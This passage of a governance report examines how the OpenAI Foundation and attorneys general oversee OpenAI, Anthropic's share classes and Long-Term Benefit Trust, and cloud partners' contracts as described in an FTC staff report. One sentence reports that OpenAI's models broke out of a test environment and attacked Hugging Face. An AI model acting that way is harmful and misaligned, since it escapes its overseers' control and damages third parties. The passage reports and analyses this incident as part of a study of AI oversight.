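The memorandum is a contract, so Bonta's office can sue to enforce it, and both sides have agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. Bonta also made his decision on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could therefore argue that he never validly agreed to the restructuring. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

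As Delaware's attorney general, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of non-profits. Her office identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She can sue if the Foundation's directors breach their duties to the mission, and after the restructuring she said that her office was "not shy" about going to court for the public.

Under public benefit corporation law, only shareholders can complain that directors have struck the wrong balance. The attorneys general can get around this limit because the Foundation is a charity. In principle, they could act if the Foundation's board kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

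In practice, the attorneys general would need evidence of those reasons, and the committee does not publish its deliberations. The published conditions also do not let either office halt a release itself, and the notice period gives an attorney general three weeks to go to court but no veto. These powers are better suited to stopping a change in OpenAI's structure, which takes months and produces documents, than to stopping a model release planned for the following week.

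### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's control means less because its board and the company's board have mostly the same members. Before July 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. That month OpenAI added David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Nine of the Foundation's ten directors then sat on both boards.

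These nine people have to supervise themselves. As directors of the Foundation, they owe their loyalty to its mission and the public, but on the company's board they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security matters. If they think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's right to dismiss them is a very weak check and would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering special powers for the non-profit, the Financial Times suggested that one motive might be to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid.

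OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". It can also point out that a single board oversaw the whole organisation before 2025, but that board put the mission ahead of investors on every subject, so its members did not have to switch between two sets of duties. The attorneys general seem to have recognised the problem, since they required annual training on these duties for anyone who serves on both boards. Training can help directors who forget which role they are in, but it cannot stop a director from favouring one role over the other.

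In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is evidence that the board also recruits people who are uncomfortable with the company's direction.

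If Christiano serves only on the Foundation's board, he meets Delaware's requirement for a second separate director. California's narrower wording calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

### The Foundation's interest in the share price

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion, nearly all of it in one company. Taylor presents this concentration as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to making society more resilient to AI.

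Because the Foundation owns shares in the company, caution can also be expensive for it. A delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $9.5 billion on paper at the March 2026 valuation. The safety committee must ignore that loss, because the mission-only rule excludes the financial interests of shareholders, including the Foundation. But a director could sincerely believe that $9.5 billion of medical research would benefit humanity more than another month of testing. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish that belief from a commercial motive.

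The warrant strengthens the incentive to grow quickly. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed where the public needs caution. Its 15-year horizon gives the Foundation a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but it pays nothing if the share price rises only ninefold, so it rewards gambles on very fast growth more than steady progress. The bias is weaker than it would be for an investor, because the directors do not receive the money themselves.

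### Has the Foundation used its power?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Other experts told CalMatters that the company could end up in control in many ways, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. While the attorneys general were still reviewing its plans, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to Bonta that many of the critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

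Weissman's claim was already too strong in 2025, because the non-profit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, though it could not make the dismissal last. Kolter gave better evidence at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee can therefore delay a release, but his testimony does not show whether it could win a serious dispute, since the company may have found these delays easy to accept.

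The committee's members work part-time, and nobody has publicly identified any staff who help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give grants, and by early September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led to the attack.

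Not For Private Gain regards the lack of staff as a possible breach of the company's duty to support the Foundation. Under the California memorandum, however, the company must provide the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore insist on a safety staff, so if the committee lacks one, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not asked for it.

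### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock exchange listing in June 2026. A confidential filing lets regulators review a prospectus before the public sees it. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would also lower the minimum shareholding needed to sue over how the board balances profit and mission, from about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation to $2 million. An investor who thought the board had sacrificed too much profit could then sue, except over safety and security, where the certificate requires directors to disregard profit.

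Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. New public investors alone could not remove the Foundation's rights, because the Foundation must approve any change that weakens them and give California 21 days' notice. But underwriters may argue that the shares would sell for more if the Foundation's rights were weaker, and a higher price would make the Foundation's holding worth more. The decision would then rest with the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the board of the company that wants to list.

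## Anthropic: investors without votes, a trust that elects directors and a founders' majority

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its two largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, own 28% of it but cannot vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Seven of the founders own a single special share that decides the election of the other three directors.

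### Investors in the private company

Amazon began mainly as a lender. It committed up to $4 billion in 2023 and by 2025 had paid $8 billion for convertible notes, loans the lender can turn into shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it also bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*. Google had invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

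Neither company had a seat on Anthropic's board. Other investors, who held voting preferred shares, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under earlier versions of the charter, some decisions listed in an unpublished agreement with investors could require the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Three of five directors are only 60%, so a bare majority could not have overruled her on those decisions. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule, though loops thought the agreement probably still gave her some powers.

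### A trust that elects directors

A public benefit corporation's shareholders normally elect its directors, but Anthropic created Class T stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it closed its Series C funding round in May 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that this stock gave the trustees the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

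The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic designed it to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and Class T stock has no economic rights, so the trustees would lose no money if a delay cost Anthropic's shareholders billions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI's shares. The trustees are also a separate body from Anthropic's board, whereas most of the Foundation's directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

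The Trust is weaker in another respect, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Before the listing, the company had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. In loops's view, this was probably meant to let the Trust try to stop such an action through the directors it had elected.

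### The wait for a majority

In 2023 Anthropic said that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, in steps that depended on time and how much money the company had raised. The charter allowed a faster schedule. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a critic who obtained the document from the State of Delaware, reports that the Trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three of five from that November.

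The trustees took longer than that to fill the seats. By the end of 2024 they had elected one director, the technology executive Jay Kreps. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. The Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors that same February, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In April the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave their directors four of the seven seats.

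That majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The charter at that time gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the Trust's directors therefore could not outvote the two founders on the board and the investors' director if those three voted together.

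Anthropic met its four-year promise, and the trustees may have left seats empty because they were content with the existing board or wanted to choose carefully. But the trustees' right to elect directors restrains managers only through the directors they elect, and for most of the Trust's first three years those directors were too few to win a vote.

### The argument that the Trust was powerless

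AI Lab Watch had earlier raised the possibility that the Trust was powerless because of what Anthropic calls "failsafe" provisions, which allow a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not initially disclose how large the supermajority had to be, and it did not publish the trust agreement. If shareholders could easily abolish the Trust, the trustees might avoid serious conflict with them, which could make the Trust ineffective even if nobody ever used the failsafe.

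AI Lab Watch learned the voting thresholds from the charter but found little else of importance in it, and concluded that its concerns "all still stand in some form". It counted the absence of anything worse as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, since by then there would be more experience of how it worked and more at stake. The possible need for correction is a good reason to have a failsafe, especially for a body that picks its own members, but it does not justify keeping the trust agreement secret.

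The critics' worry also applied less to Amazon and Google, which held no voting shares, than to other shareholders. The two companies had the most obvious commercial reasons to want a compliant board, but they could not have contributed to a supermajority if the agreement counted only voting shares. In that case, the votes would have had to come from founders, employees and venture investors.

The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited the trustees' choice of directors. Another clause that had worried critics seems harmless. It allows the company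 and groups of long-standing shareholders to enforce the trust agreement, but only if the trustees break it.

### Five classes of stock

In the public offering, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price in a private sale. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion of this. The seven companies make chips or sell computing, and most supply Anthropic directly or through partners.

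Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, calls the resulting structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
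| F | One share, held by a company that seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The Trust elects four directors through the Class T share, which has no vote on general matters. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on those matters through the Class F share, which has no vote in the election of the Trust's directors.

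Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. An investment fund that bought Amazon's shares could therefore vote them, although Amazon cannot. The conversion also makes the shares easier to sell, because the buyer gets the same stock that trades on Nasdaq.

Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Because the shares are Class N, they do not give whoever runs the fund a block of votes.

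### Amazon's 14.6% and its 12% cap

After the offering and the private sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, all of it Class N. These figures exclude the extra shares that the underwriters bought, which reduced both percentages slightly. At $83 a share, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Outsiders had found it hard to measure private stakes, and weeks before the listing an analyst at the data company PitchBook had estimated Google's at about 5.6%.

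Amazon converted only part of its notes at the listing. Converting the rest would raise its holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon made the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offer price, each dollar of the notes with the lower conversion price would convert into shares worth about $40.

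A cap prevents Amazon from doing so at once. It can convert notes only while its stake stays at or below 12%, unless it waives the limit, which it did not do for the listing. The 14.6% holding can be consistent with the 12% cap because the two percentages almost certainly have different denominators. The 14.6% is a share of existing stock, and 董 reports that the cap applies to Anthropic's "partially diluted" capital, a larger total that includes some shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

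The numbers fit this explanation. If 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the outstanding stock, about 13.3 billion shares are outstanding. For the same holding to be exactly 12%, the total would have to be about 16.2 billion. That is plausible as a partly diluted total, because Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each, including all promised shares.

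The notes that Amazon cannot yet convert remain debts of Anthropic, and Amazon can convert more of them in later quarters as the cap allows. Amazon loses little by waiting, because the notes rise in value with the share price and lenders are normally paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy. Its financial interest in Anthropic is therefore closer to 23.6% than to 14.6%. It would have no voting power at either level, because the notes convert into non-voting shares.

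### How the founders vote their share

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

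Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give them extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The following month Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

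The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. While all seven remain in the LLC, four of them can cast the whole 50.1% as a block and win any general vote. If no majority agrees, the 50.1% is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the Class A votes divide 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, and the ordinary shareholders in effect decide the matter.

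The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total, roughly an eighth of the company. Excluding the shares of Amazon, Google and the other private buyers, there are at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares, so the founders hold at least 17% or 18% of that class. Together with the 50.1% of the general vote that Class F carries, this gives them about 59% if all seven vote together. Issuing new Class A shares can reduce the extra 9 points but cannot reduce the Class F percentage.

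Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the founders gave away that proportion of their Class A shares, they would own about 2.5% of the company and still have a majority of the general vote. Under the terms, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. Founders may also still vote shares they have donated. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

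Bennedsen and Wolfenzon's model gives a reason to worry about this combination. If a deal that benefited the founders cost Anthropic $100 million, the founders would bear about $12.5 million of the loss now and $2.5 million after their donations. People who give away most of a fortune may be less tempted by money than the model assumes, and the founders would also need board approval for such a deal. But the model applies to any private benefit, including the freedom to pursue a favourite project at the shareholders' expense.

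### Four directors and three

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and the voting preferred investors elected one. A general vote, which the founders control, now fills all three seats. The listing thus gave the founders control of the seat that outside investors had filled, while the Trust's number of seats stayed the same. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote or election of directors.

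The Trust also needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats, according to Zinner. Without that approval, it can be sure of filling only three of the seven board seats. Even with all four, its majority is a single seat, which it can lose if a seat is vacant, as happened in the months after Kreps resigned, or if one of its directors dissents.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Companies often have this status because of a founders' majority like Anthropic's 50.1%, but Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, attributed Anthropic's status to the Trust's power over the board. The exemption is the same either way, and Anthropic uses it to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on the nominating and governance committee, whose members would otherwise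 have to be independent.

Anthropic seems to have two controlling shareholders under the definition in section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. The Founder LLC has a majority of the votes in the general election of directors, and the Trust alone elects the directors who make up most of the board. Amazon and Google meet none of the definition's conditions. A shareholder could therefore challenge a deal with the founders as self-dealing by a controller, but could not challenge a cloud contract with Amazon on that ground.

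In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is a specialist in AI safety. The Trust elected both, so the trustees' choices matter more on safety than a count of board votes suggests.

### When founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on who fills the Trust's seats. They cannot overrule the Trust alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing them to do so together with employees. This explains the purpose of Class E, the stock that employees receive, which carries no claim on profits. Its holders vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections and which presumably include the Trust's powers.

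On this reading, the new structure largely removes the danger that AI Lab Watch described, because investors can no longer use the failsafe on their own. But it creates another danger, because the people who can now overrule the Trust are the managers its directors supervise and those managers' staff.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 suggests how such a vote might go, since its employees helped to bring Sam Altman back without any legal power over the board. If Anthropic's Trust tried to remove a popular chief executive, employees could support the chief executive by voting instead of resigning en masse. A vote would probably damage the company less, and it would give the trustees time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. It would also make resistance easier, since employees risk much less by voting than by resigning.

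Employees may not always side with the founders. Some joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety and could refuse to help founders weaken the Trust for commercial reasons. But many employees own shares, so a decision by the Trust that threatened the share price would also threaten their savings. If the required majority among employees is large, a committed minority could protect the Trust, but popular founders could easily win a bare majority.

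### Who chooses the trustees

Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Neither shareholders nor founders vote on the appointments. However, Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, so the founders can object before a trustee takes office. An objection would not be binding, but the four trustees need a good working relationship with the company and may well listen.

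One of the five seats was empty at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

Anthropic describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current members are strong on the last three, and Stubbs has advised the US government on national security, but none made their career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of its membership, though trustees can take advice, and their main task is to choose directors rather than to judge models.

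### As founders leave

The Class F share keeps its full 50.1% as long as at least three founders remain in the LLC, and a majority of those remaining decides how to vote it. As founders leave, control could therefore become more concentrated before it ends. Three founders can control the general vote if five remain, and two can if only three remain.

The share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Ordinary Class A shareholders then decide the general vote in proportion to their shares. The board also divides at that point into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so only two or three of the seven board seats come up for election in any year. Shareholders will normally need cause to remove a director before the term ends.

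A buyer that acquired every Class A share at that stage still could not choose most of the board, because the Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust will certainly be the most powerful single shareholder then, but "run" overstates its power, because it chooses directors and has no authority over strategy.

The charter also provides for the Class T share to cease to exist or pass to another holder. If the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but these are a modest safeguard because the public cannot enforce them.

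### Protection from investors

The strongest argument for the structure is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as the prospectus acknowledges, "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If they had ordinary votes, they could support directors who favoured their cloud services or discouraged products that competed with theirs. Under one share, one vote, Amazon and Google would together have 28% of the votes, which would give them considerable influence because most other shareholders are much smaller.

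Investors with non-voting shares currently cannot elect or remove any director. Selling their shares to a hostile buyer would not give it a path to control either, even though the shares would gain votes. Holding non-voting shares does not limit the leverage these investors may have through their contracts, which include Anthropic's commitments to buy more than $230 billion of cloud services.

The structure also protects the directors from ordinary public investors. A fund that thought Anthropic was wasting money on safety tests could sell its shares or complain, but it could not replace the board. KSL's Reuters report describes this as a way for Anthropic to pursue what it believes is best for humanity. The founders could also use this freedom to release models faster than investors wanted, because nothing in the share structure favours caution over speed.

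Shares with unequal votes have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that unequal votes cause good results, because the most promising companies are the ones whose founders can insist on extra votes and still find buyers. The figures also measure returns to shareholders, not whether the public is safer.

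### Founders whom few can remove

Outside shareholders could do very little if the founders made a serious mistake. Only the directors could remove Dario Amodei as chief executive against the founders' wishes. All four of the Trust's directors would have to agree unless one of the other three joined them, and with one seat empty they would not have a majority. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but they would have to find a successor willing to dismiss a founder and, for one seat, obtain the additional approval. The founders and employees could then try to overrule them.

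Defenders of the structure can answer that outsiders also have little power at other founder-controlled technology companies, where no trust elects a majority of the board. On paper, Anthropic's founders are easier to dismiss than founders who hold most of the votes for every board seat. They gave up the power to choose most of the directors who supervise them, and they did not regain it when the company listed.

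Critics also see danger in letting Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's independent directors do. Fortune (2026) discusses Fried and Reiter's warning, drawn from Ben & Jerry's, that self-appointing guardians can defeat their own mission. Because the trustees lose no money from a bad decision, they are free to accept a costly delay but could also persist in a foolish one.

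The override partly remedies that problem by letting founders and employees correct the trustees if they go badly wrong. But founders will also be tempted to call the trustees wrong for doing their job. Requiring the agreement of someone outside the company, such as a court or a panel of independent experts, would make the override slower but harder for the founders to misuse.

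## Cloud and chip suppliers as shareholders: what their contracts give them

Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares on general matters, so most of their influence must come from contracts. The same was true of Microsoft at OpenAI. The companies keep most of the terms secret. The fullest public account comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which made all five hand over documents in 2024.

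### How the FTC obtained the documents

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order a company to answer questions about its business even when it has no enforcement case in mind. In January 2024 the Commission sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. It asked for their partnership agreements, the reasons behind them, and any analysis of the agreements' effect on competition that senior managers had received. It also asked how far each company could influence its partner's product launches, prices and hiring.

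The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents staff findings based on material the companies sent until September 2024. The staff had board notes and strategy papers that no outsider had seen, but they blacked out or anonymised much of the detail because they had to protect trade secrets. Many findings apply to "at least one" partnership that the staff do not identify, so it would be a mistake to assume that Microsoft, for example, held all the rights described.

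### Revenue shares, consultation and parity

By late 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google had committed $2.55 billion to it. Press reports described revenue-sharing in all three partnerships, and the companies' internal documents confirmed it in more than one. Unlike a claim on profits, a revenue share pays out even in years when the developer makes a loss. Some of the documents described a full takeover of the developer as a possibility, though others were less favorable to the idea.

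At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Notice gives an investor time to object before a decision is final, though neither right is a veto. A shared director can also connect two companies. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in 2023. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024, a spokesperson said Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI.

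Several agreements restricted what the developer could do with other cloud companies. The most specific restriction the FTC staff describe is a parity clause. In at least one partnership, it effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold through its own API, so the developer could not release a new model through the API first or keep a much better version for its direct customers. One cloud company wrote that it had sought parity in launch dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing.

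A parity clause ties a model's launch on the supplier's cloud to its launch elsewhere. If the supplier's cloud is not ready, the developer has to wait or ask for a waiver, but the clause does not let the supplier order or forbid a release.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Each developer promised to spend a large part of its partner's investment on that partner's cloud, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon could therefore get the whole sum back as revenue and still keep its claim on Anthropic's shares. Amazon has to buy chips and electricity to provide the service, but after counting the revenue, the arrangement still cost it much less than $4 billion.

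One cloud company claimed publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals that different teams negotiated, but internal documents suggest otherwise. Several companies appeared to link the two, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, if the developer ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, a fallback that an ordinary investor doesn't have.

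In return, the developers received discounts on computing as well as money. Some of these discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, although Google already offered the public about 56% off some AI computing for a three-year commitment. The staff did not compare these discounts with those that other large customers negotiate in private, so it is unclear how favourable they were.

### Access to models, engineers and figures

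All three cloud companies also make their own AI models, so their access to a partner's technology has commercial value beyond the partnership. More than one agreement gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to sell products based on it. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" to learning how to develop advanced models itself. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

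At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, which can transfer engineering knowledge that is hard to write down. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. Developers could benefit too, because cloud engineers helped them fix technical failures. In at least one case, a developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products.

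The cloud companies also learned about the developers' business. At least one received customer numbers for the developer's own API, and one saw weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share such figures. A cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need. This information helps a company decide where to build data centres and which chips to design.

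Chip design gives the suppliers another reason to want these partnerships. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### The dissent and the critics

The two Republican commissioners at the time, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section, on "areas to watch". In that section, the staff discuss whether the partnerships could deprive other developers of computing and engineers, make it expensive to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies an advantage through confidential information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation and advised readers to skip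 the section or "read it with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves.

This is a fair criticism of the predictions, and the staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. But the disputed section also contains evidence. In 2023, for example, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. The dissent did not dispute the account of the contracts, and Ferguson welcomed the "valuable insights" the staff drew from company documents.

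Lina Khan, who chaired the Commission, drew a stronger conclusion when the FTC announced the report, saying it showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in". By contrast, the Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the report as a "nothing-burger" without any disturbing findings. The report contains no accusation of lawbreaking, but that does not clear the companies, because the staff expressly did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

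In *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, Squire Patton Boggs expected the Trump administration to examine the AI sector more closely, but in August 2025 Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* still described the FTC report's significance as uncertain.

### Anthropic's commitments in late 2026

Anthropic's amended IPO prospectus of 2 November 2026 gives the minimum amounts the company must spend under its contracts with three cloud companies, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

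| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is slightly less strict, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

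The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing and infrastructure. The total does not include another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing that Anthropic expects to buy on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

These commitments are now larger than the suppliers' investments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend about one dollar with Amazon for each dollar Amazon agreed to invest. By the listing Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic's new minimum commitment to it was about six dollars per dollar invested. Google had invested about $33 billion, including its purchase at the listing, and the minimum commitment to Google was about $3.70 per dollar. Anthropic therefore has to get most of the money for these commitments from customers, lenders and other investors.

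In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion more than covered its computing and infrastructure cost of $9.9 billion. Commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the following twelve months, but Sean reports that Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing.

### Sales through the suppliers' marketplaces

Many businesses buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that these sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it must have been below 44% in the third quarter.

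Anthropic says in the prospectus that these sales give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". The cloud companies can see what customers pay for Claude, and they also sell those customers their own models, such as Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. Anthropic also warns that having partners who are investors, customers and competitors at once creates conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

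Losing a marketplace would probably cost Anthropic less than these percentages suggest. The 44% is divided among three cloud companies, and if one of them stopped offering Claude, some customers would buy directly from Anthropic. But a cloud company could hurt Anthropic while still offering Claude, for instance by promoting its own models more heavily or asking for a higher fee at contract renewal.

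### Suppliers that bought shares at the listing

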